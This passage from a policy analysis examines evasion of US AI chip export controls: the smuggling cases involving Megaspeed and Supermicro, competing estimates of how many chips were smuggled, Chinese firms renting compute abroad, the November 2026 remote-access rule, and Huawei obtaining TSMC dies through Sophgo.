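The second case, involving the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, is less clear. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports describing Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and adds that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers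 holding the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Some or all of them may be in China, but they may also have been in warehouses or in transit, or Megaspeed may have sold them to buyers allowed to have them. The difference doesn't show where they went, because it comes from subtracting a count of chips in certain buildings from a running total of imports.

The official chronology comes mostly from the Commerce and Justice Departments' *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

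| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
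| 16 November 2026 | The two departments publicly confirm the investigation |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors announce charges against a businessman who allegedly bought servers for Megaspeed |

What happened to the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry in the summer of 2025 is disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia intervened. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, and that the Justice Department later requested and received the case. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice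 Department*.

The case became political in November 2026, and the administration then announced tighter chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

The December charges connect the two cases. In the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, worked with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of them with ties to the Chinese military. Supermicro says it had blocked Megaspeed as a customer in February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports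 that prosecutors allege Liaw later tried to order more than 1,000 servers through another company, knowing that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At eight chips to a server, that would be more than 8,000 chips.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself, which describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". Shao is a fugitive, so a court may not test the allegations against him for years. A week before the charges, Huang told Congress that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. But Nvidia delayed a quarterly report that same week while it examined possible export violations.

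The charges also do not explain the 50,000 chips. They concern servers made by Supermicro, but in April 2026 Epoch AI understood Megaspeed's suppliers to be Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. Epoch AI therefore treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate cases. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, its list counts those servers twice.

### Counting what left the legal trade

Epoch AI built two models of chip smuggling, one of how chips leave the legal trade and one of their sale in China. The first, the diversion model, starts from public allegations about 2024 and 2025 in indictments and journalists' reports.

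| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | about 18,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the total, and courts have not yet established most of that total. A plea deal supports one of the few firmer entries, a batch of 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global.

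Epoch AI first lowers the list's total by assuming that the allegations are about 80% accurate overall, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips did. It then scales the result up because prosecutors and reporters presumably miss most smuggling. Its central assumption is that they have detected about 25% of it.

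A rough version of the sum shows how much depends on that last number. With the midpoint of each range, the known cases shrink from 282,000 to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If that is 25% of the true amount, the total is about 600,000. If it is 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, the total is only 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all the assumptions at once, gave a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone covers nearly all of that spread. (Epoch AI gives its range for the rate as 10% to 80% in the main text and as 10% to 60% in a note. At 60%, the rough sum comes to 250,000.)

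Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on studies of other offences, which found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It reasoned that catching a smuggler once also exposes earlier shipments, so a shipment is easier to detect than to stop.

The detection rate may be higher than 25%, which implies undetected smuggling three times as large as all the known cases combined. Two very large schemes dominate those cases, and large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones because billion-dollar orders attract auditors. If so, dividing the known total by 25% gives too high an estimate. However, ten months passed between the Supermicro shipments of May 2025 and the first charges, so other cases of that size could be under investigation now without anyone outside the government knowing.

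### Counting what was for sale

The second model, for resale, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumed that a seller usually handled about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, but allowed for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20 and one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also assumed that such sellers handled about 82% of the trade and that buyers arranged the rest themselves.

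The estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because multiplying two uncertain numbers produces a few very large totals.

Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate because both models allow for a small chance of very large totals, which pull the average up. Averaging also made the interval narrower than that of either model. This is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated, but five cases from press reports appear on both models' lists. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, though its diversion model alone doesn't support that much confidence.

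### Other estimates

The earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. The table, based on Epoch AI's comparison, gives medians with 90% intervals in brackets.

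| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

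The estimates differ less on the number of chips than on their total computing power, because they use different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. ChinaTalk assumed that more were H100s.

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

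CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Taken at face value, the listed stock came to around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several brokers may have been advertising the same servers.

Paper records show far less smuggling. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its total is a minimum and a poor measure of the size of the trade.

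### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs statistics provide a check independent of indictments and news reports. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries, in an analysis summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

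Smuggling would produce such a gap because the exporter has a strong reason to hide the shipment, while the importer, whose purchase is legal in China, has little. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a large amount for one route and a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

Trade figures also differ for reasons other than smuggling. Malaysia may record a server shipped through Singapore or Hong Kong as an export to that place, while China records it as an import from Malaysia. Many servers contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling, and the figures support little more than that.

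Malaysia's own imports are a weaker clue, though they attracted attention earlier. Taiwanese data showed that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The surge raised suspicions that chips were being rerouted to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap over two years was smuggled chips, it equals only about half of Malaysia's imports in those four months. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

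### Does smuggling make the controls pointless?

Critics argue that if Chinese companies can get the best American chips anyway, the controls only cost Nvidia sales. Smuggled chips do have drawbacks for the buyer, but some are smaller than defenders of the controls might hope.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. In one deal, about 2,000 chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the price of 4,800 chips rose from $180 million to $230 million, an increase of only 28%. A buyer who pays double gets half the computing power that an American competitor gets for the same money.

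That buyer's legal alternative was the H20. According to Epoch AI's figures, China spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the halt of April 2025 and got the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, or $35,000 at double the price. Even a high mark-up therefore does little to deter a buyer who wants chips for training, because the H20 costs more than twice as much for the same computing power. The H20 was better value for running models than this comparison suggests, because it has fast memory.

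Chips also appear not to have been especially scarce in China. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States. Smuggling may not fully explain this, because Chinese data centres also held chips bought legally before the rules tightened.

Buyers with the right contacts seem to have got new chips quickly. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in volume around the end of 2024. By May 2025 several Chinese distributors were selling one of them, the B200, to data centre suppliers, according to a Financial Times investigation reposted as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Washington had recently stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China, and the newspaper estimated that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled in the three months after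 the halt. The halt apparently pushed some H20 buyers to the black market, so it denied China less computing power than the lost H20 sales suggest.

The effect of losing the manufacturer's support is harder to assess. AI servers break down, and the owner of a smuggled one cannot easily send it back to the manufacturer, whose records would show that it was supposed to be somewhere else. The owner has to rely on local repairers and spare parts, and presumably loses some computing time. The amount is unknown because these owners do not publish their failure rates.

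A company that wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place at a planned time, so uncertain supply may matter more to it than any of this. Several Shenzhen traders told the New York Times that customers usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at once. According to *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, a report on the Biden administration's controls, stricter site checks by Nvidia and server makers and closer scrutiny in Singapore and Taiwan made large orders harder and led some companies to stop buying. But US prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, that would be about 16,000 chips, enough for a serious training cluster.

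Smuggling would make the controls pointless in the broad sense that Sullivan described only if it supplied about as much computing power as Chinese companies would have bought freely. None of the estimates comes close to showing that. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would have been about 7% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and China has several of the world's largest internet companies. Smuggling on that scale would still have been a serious failure, because it would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power.

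The controls do much worse at the narrower military aim of 2022, because a weapons laboratory can afford to pay double for the few chips it needs. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Purchases this small would not show up in any of the estimates above, and no realistic level of enforcement could reliably stop them.

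## How did Chinese companies use restricted chips without importing them?

A company in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre by sending its program and data there over the internet and downloading the finished model. Until 19 November 2026, the export controls did not plainly cover this, because they restricted shipments of chips and no chips were going to China. Available estimates suggest that Chinese companies rented about as much computing power abroad as smugglers brought into China, and possibly much more.

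### Why renting did not count as exporting

In January 2009, long before it controlled any AI chip, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that foreigners could use software on American servers from abroad as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

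Under this reading, the customer receives the results of a calculation, while the machine stays where it is. From November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore rent thousands of H100s from a nearby data centre without a US licence, even though it needed a licence to buy a single one.

### Renting from Americans, renting from others, and buying abroad

Some Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies. The best-known case is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* summarised an earlier Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies under US restrictions were using American chips through intermediaries, for less than one might expect.

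Others rent chips from data centre companies that are neither American nor Chinese. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. It describes these rentals as neither secret nor illicit. Many customers have reserved computing power for five to seven years.

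When a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary outside China, it owns them, so the 2023 licence requirement applies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and of using these Nvidia Blackwell products in Thailand, probably to train its models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios treated this as a breach of the export rules, and Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Buying the servers without a licence would have been a violation wherever they were located, but if Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand from a company entitled to own them, it is much less clear that anyone broke a rule.

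In practice, renting can also be hard to distinguish from owning. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on Alibaba's behalf. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, also sold computing power to Chinese customers from Southeast Asian data centres. If an operator buys chips to one customer's order and reserves them for that customer for most of the chips' working life, the customer has nearly everything an owner has except legal title.

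### How much did they rent?

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents from them, because the companies do not publish the figure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is so wide because King measured different things at each end.

The upper figure is an estimate of all the computing power that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented worldwide. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not run cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the computing power that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers left about 11 million. King then examined a leftover category of smaller Nvidia customers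 and ended with about 9 million available for rent. The data cannot narrow this further because they record who owns chips, not who uses them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the big cloud companies rent out part of what they own.

The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported. It leaves out any deals they missed, so the true amount is at least this high, provided the reports are accurate. King thinks the true amount is probably near the low end of the range.

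Rental prices support that view. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, or about $63,000 a year. If one B300 does the work of 2.5 to 3.5 H100s, renting 9 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost at least $160 billion. Large customers on long contracts pay less than the hourly price, but even at half that rate the total is implausibly high for China's technology companies. Renting the lower estimate of chips would cost $12 billion to $17 billion at the same hourly price, which a few companies the size of ByteDance could afford together.

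ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave a median estimate of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range to each known or suspected cluster, including those of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered clusters. The Oracle cluster in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, based its estimate on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It arrived at almost the same total for all of China's computing power, though its author said the method involved a lot of guesswork.

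How much rented chips add to China's computing power depends on the estimate of what China already had. King says even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise it by more than 60%. If that refers to King's low estimate of 670,000 H100-equivalents, it implies that there were no more than about 1.1 million inside China. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million there, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips. Measured against that total, King's low estimate adds 37% and ChinaTalk's own median estimate adds 56%.

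Chinese companies can probably use rented chips overseas for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training the heaviest traffic runs between chips in the same building, so the distance to Beijing matters little. According to Carnegie, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and gives priority to overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad seem likely to be a bigger obstacle than the delay, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

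Renting chips is better for the customer than buying smuggled ones in most respects, because the operator can buy the newest models openly, have the manufacturer repair them and install thousands together. But the customer can lose access overnight if the operator or its government ends the service. For four years, the US government had the power to cut off access to rented chips but made little use of it.

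### Attempts before November 2026

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. This would have given the government information it lacked, but would not have limited how much computing power anyone could rent. In 2026 ChinaTalk was still urging the Commerce Department to put the proposal into effect. ChinaTalk had asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would give even a rough indication.

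In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend the export controls to remote access, after an earlier attempt had stalled. He argued that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law by the time BIS acted, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

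BIS did address remote access in one rule. In January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales, it required the buyer to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote users. The applicant also had to list any remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. These conditions applied only to exporters seeking a licence under that policy.

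In June 2026, BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, addressing confusion that the US government had partly caused. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains how the confusion arose. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the 2023 licence requirement for selling the most powerful chips to Chinese-headquartered buyers into a new section that required licences worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. Exporters could then wonder whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, which would have let them sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, without a licence. BIS said in the guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied to such sales.

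The guidance did, however, let genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". It therefore settled who could buy chips but did not change the rules on renting them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS published its remote-access rule on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

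The rule does not redefine renting as exporting. BIS instead made the licence for the chip depend on whom the data centre would serve. Following the account by Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence under this control when all of the following are true:

1. The item is an AI chip or a computer on the control list under 3A090 or 4A090. High-bandwidth memory is outside this control, and so is a chip like the H20 that falls below the list's limits.
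2. The supplier is exporting it, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country.
3. The supplier has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the transaction that a data centre will use it to provide computing power to certain customers.
4. Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.
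5. The computing power provided to them exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, added up across chips.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly 95 standard servers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) used nearly the same conversion for the AI Diffusion Rule, equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s. With B200s, the limit is only about 300 chips, and Tencent's Japanese contract covers nearly 50 times that number. A company training a leading model cannot stay below the threshold, though a university group or a small start-up can.

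The limit covers a customer's total across "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot get around it by spreading a customer over several connected sites. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would help it answer users' questions, because separate copies of a model can run in separate places. It would be much less useful for training one large model, which BIS said it wanted to prevent.

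The control also covers chips that have already left the United States. Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 500 H100s to a company based in Shenzhen. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the data centre needs no licence under this control. A year later it rents another 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, and the total rises to 12.7 million. If BIS adds the two customers together, as the wording suggests, the data centre now needs a licence even though no chip has moved. The control applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. It also applies to a foreign-made server that contains the chip but has little other American content, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

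Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which seems to put their next delivery of chips at risk more than the chips they already have. Commercial recommender systems are exempt.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if someone files monthly reports on them. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence rules on countries that tolerate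 evasion, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The document that set out the rule also tightened checks on foundries and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips located in the United States under the data-centre control. The control applies only to exports and to later movements or changes of use abroad, and a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Ohio is never exported. BIS described its target as data centres "in third countries". American authorities could at least inspect the records of domestic rentals more easily than those of rentals abroad.

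### Objections and first effects

Compliance will be expensive for some operators. They have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That wastes capacity, because an operator can no longer shift idle chips to whoever needs them. But a customer who wants hundreds of H100s usually negotiates a contract, so the operator can ask about ownership before signing. Resellers are harder to check because they may rent a large block and divide it among customers the data centre never meets.

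Operators have a stronger complaint about earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those deployments "significant but contestable". BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and companies signed multi-year contracts on that understanding. It would be unfair to penalise them now for ordinary rentals. BIS has a better case against an operator that bought chips for a single Chinese company and gave it practical control of them, since the 2023 rule already covered sales to Chinese-headquartered buyers. But that case is about ownership and depends on the details of each contract.

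The five-country licence requirement is mainly about chips disappearing on their way to a buyer. This is why it leaves out Japan, the site of Tencent's $1.2 billion deal, and exempts American companies, although Oracle's cluster for ByteDance is in Malaysia. The separate data-centre control covers rentals in Japan and, in Morrison Foerster's account, contains no comparable exemption for American operators. Singapore and Malaysia can still reasonably object that their own data centre companies must now wait for licences that their American competitors do not need. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

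Another worry is that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Chinese developers who cannot rent Nvidia chips have more reason to move their software to Huawei's, and Southeast Asian operators that are denied a licence might buy Huawei servers. Few will be available in the short run, because Huawei's output in 2025 was small next to Nvidia's. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Asian data centres' first reaction was to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. That is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

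Moonshot is the clearest example of what the rule could do. People familiar with the company told reporters anonymously that the interval between its major models could stretch from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power, which had not happened. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but the rule can hardly explain that because it was only days old. One source partly blamed American companies' efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The source added that the new computing restrictions could delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

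## How did Huawei get chips and memory made abroad?

The chips in the smuggling and rental cases were mostly Nvidia's, but Huawei designs its own AI processors, the Ascend series. Since 2020, foreign factories using American technology have needed a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei. TSMC still made nearly three million pieces of silicon that ended up with Huawei, and Samsung supplied most of the memory used with them.

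The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it. A packaging company mounts both on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires that connect them. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best processor of 2025, uses two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM. Export controls can fail at any stage of production, because different companies may handle each stage and some never see the finished product. But Huawei needs the dies, the memory and the packaging, so a shortage of memory leaves it with dies it cannot use.

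### The Sophgo orders

Huawei got chips from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers (the silicon discs on which a foundry prints dies) from TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found dies made by TSMC inside Huawei's processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. At $500 million, that is about $170 per die.

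TSMC has since cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. In August 2026 it still faced a possible US penalty of $1 billion.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the dies give China as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. Each 910C takes two dies, so 2.9 million dies make at most 1.45 million processors. RAND estimates that three 910Cs roughly match one Nvidia B200, which makes a 910C equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100. The 1.45 million processors would therefore equal nearly 1.2 million H100s, so RAND's figure leaves some room for dies that fail in packaging.

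Memory is a tighter constraint, because 1.45 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each, need 11.6 million stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates the stockpile at more than 10 million, enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascends. RAND's figure of one million is therefore possible, but making that many chips would use up most of the foreign memory, and Huawei also needed some of it for dies made by SMIC in China.

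The figure of one million is also an estimate of what Huawei could make from the dies, which it took years to use. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend processors shipped in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and forecast 805,000 for 2025. The two years together come to around 800,000 H100-equivalents, including processors with SMIC dies.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That is about two-thirds of RAND's figure of one million for the TSMC dies, and the top of Epoch's range is well above a million. RAND's comparison from spring 2025 is therefore out of date. It said the dies dwarfed even the highest estimates of smuggling, which it put at tens of thousands of chips. Huawei, however, needed only one customer account at TSMC to get its dies, rather than the many buyers and shipments that smugglers needed.

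### Making the foundry check

The definition of a restricted chip covered Sophgo's dies. By the figures above, each had a TPP of about 6,000 and a performance density above 9, well inside the upper tier of 3A090. The control failed because TSMC did not establish what it was making. RAND blames a lack of "basic due diligence".

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is less critical of foundries. BIS accepted that contracts could bar them from analysing a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files anyway. BIS's earlier guidance had not helped much. Since 2023 it had told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but a bare die has no HBM. BIS also later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits.

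The January 2025 rule put the burden on the foundry. A foundry or packaging company that ships a logic chip made at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below must presume that it is an upper-tier data-centre chip and follow the licence rules for one. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised". The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of friendly countries, has no parent in China or another embargoed country, and gives the foundry information to report to BIS every quarter.
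2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies makes the same attestation.

BIS chose transistor count over advertised speed because the foundry and the packager can check the count without relying on the customer. They multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. For TSMC's 7-nanometre process that number is about 90 million, so Huawei's die counts as 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Packages without HBM have a higher limit of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

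A designer could still exploit the transistor route. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a quarter of one, sold as a separate chip, would have about 20 billion and pass. The foundry would then no longer have to presume that the chip was restricted. Its performance density would still put it in the upper tier, however, and selling it to China without a licence would still be illegal.

The authorised route depends on a vetting form that the foundry fills in, with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether the customer seems to be paying too much. BIS meant this arrangement to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for full approval and could then have stayed authorised for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December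 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

### A rule in doubt

The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published a day earlier. After BIS shelved that rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether TSMC still needed a licence to send a suspect die to an unknown designer in, say, Singapore.

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it work. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had just told Congress that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US rules. Warren replied that he had not confirmed BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, which applied even when nobody knew the customer was a front.

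In August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, made a milder complaint. He asked BIS to state that the foundry rule remained in force, because a foundry might conclude otherwise. He added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it. Warren's reading of the legal text is better, since BIS had written that the presumption worked together with the worldwide requirement. But Moolenaar's letter describes a legal risk, and neither letter identifies a die that reached China because of it.

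Some evidence suggests that the evasion has continued. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's network switch chips for shell companies, and had also made Huawei's data-centre CPU on a 5-nanometre process. Neither is an AI processor, and some of this production may predate the rule. But each chip TSMC makes for Huawei frees capacity at SMIC for Ascend AI processors.

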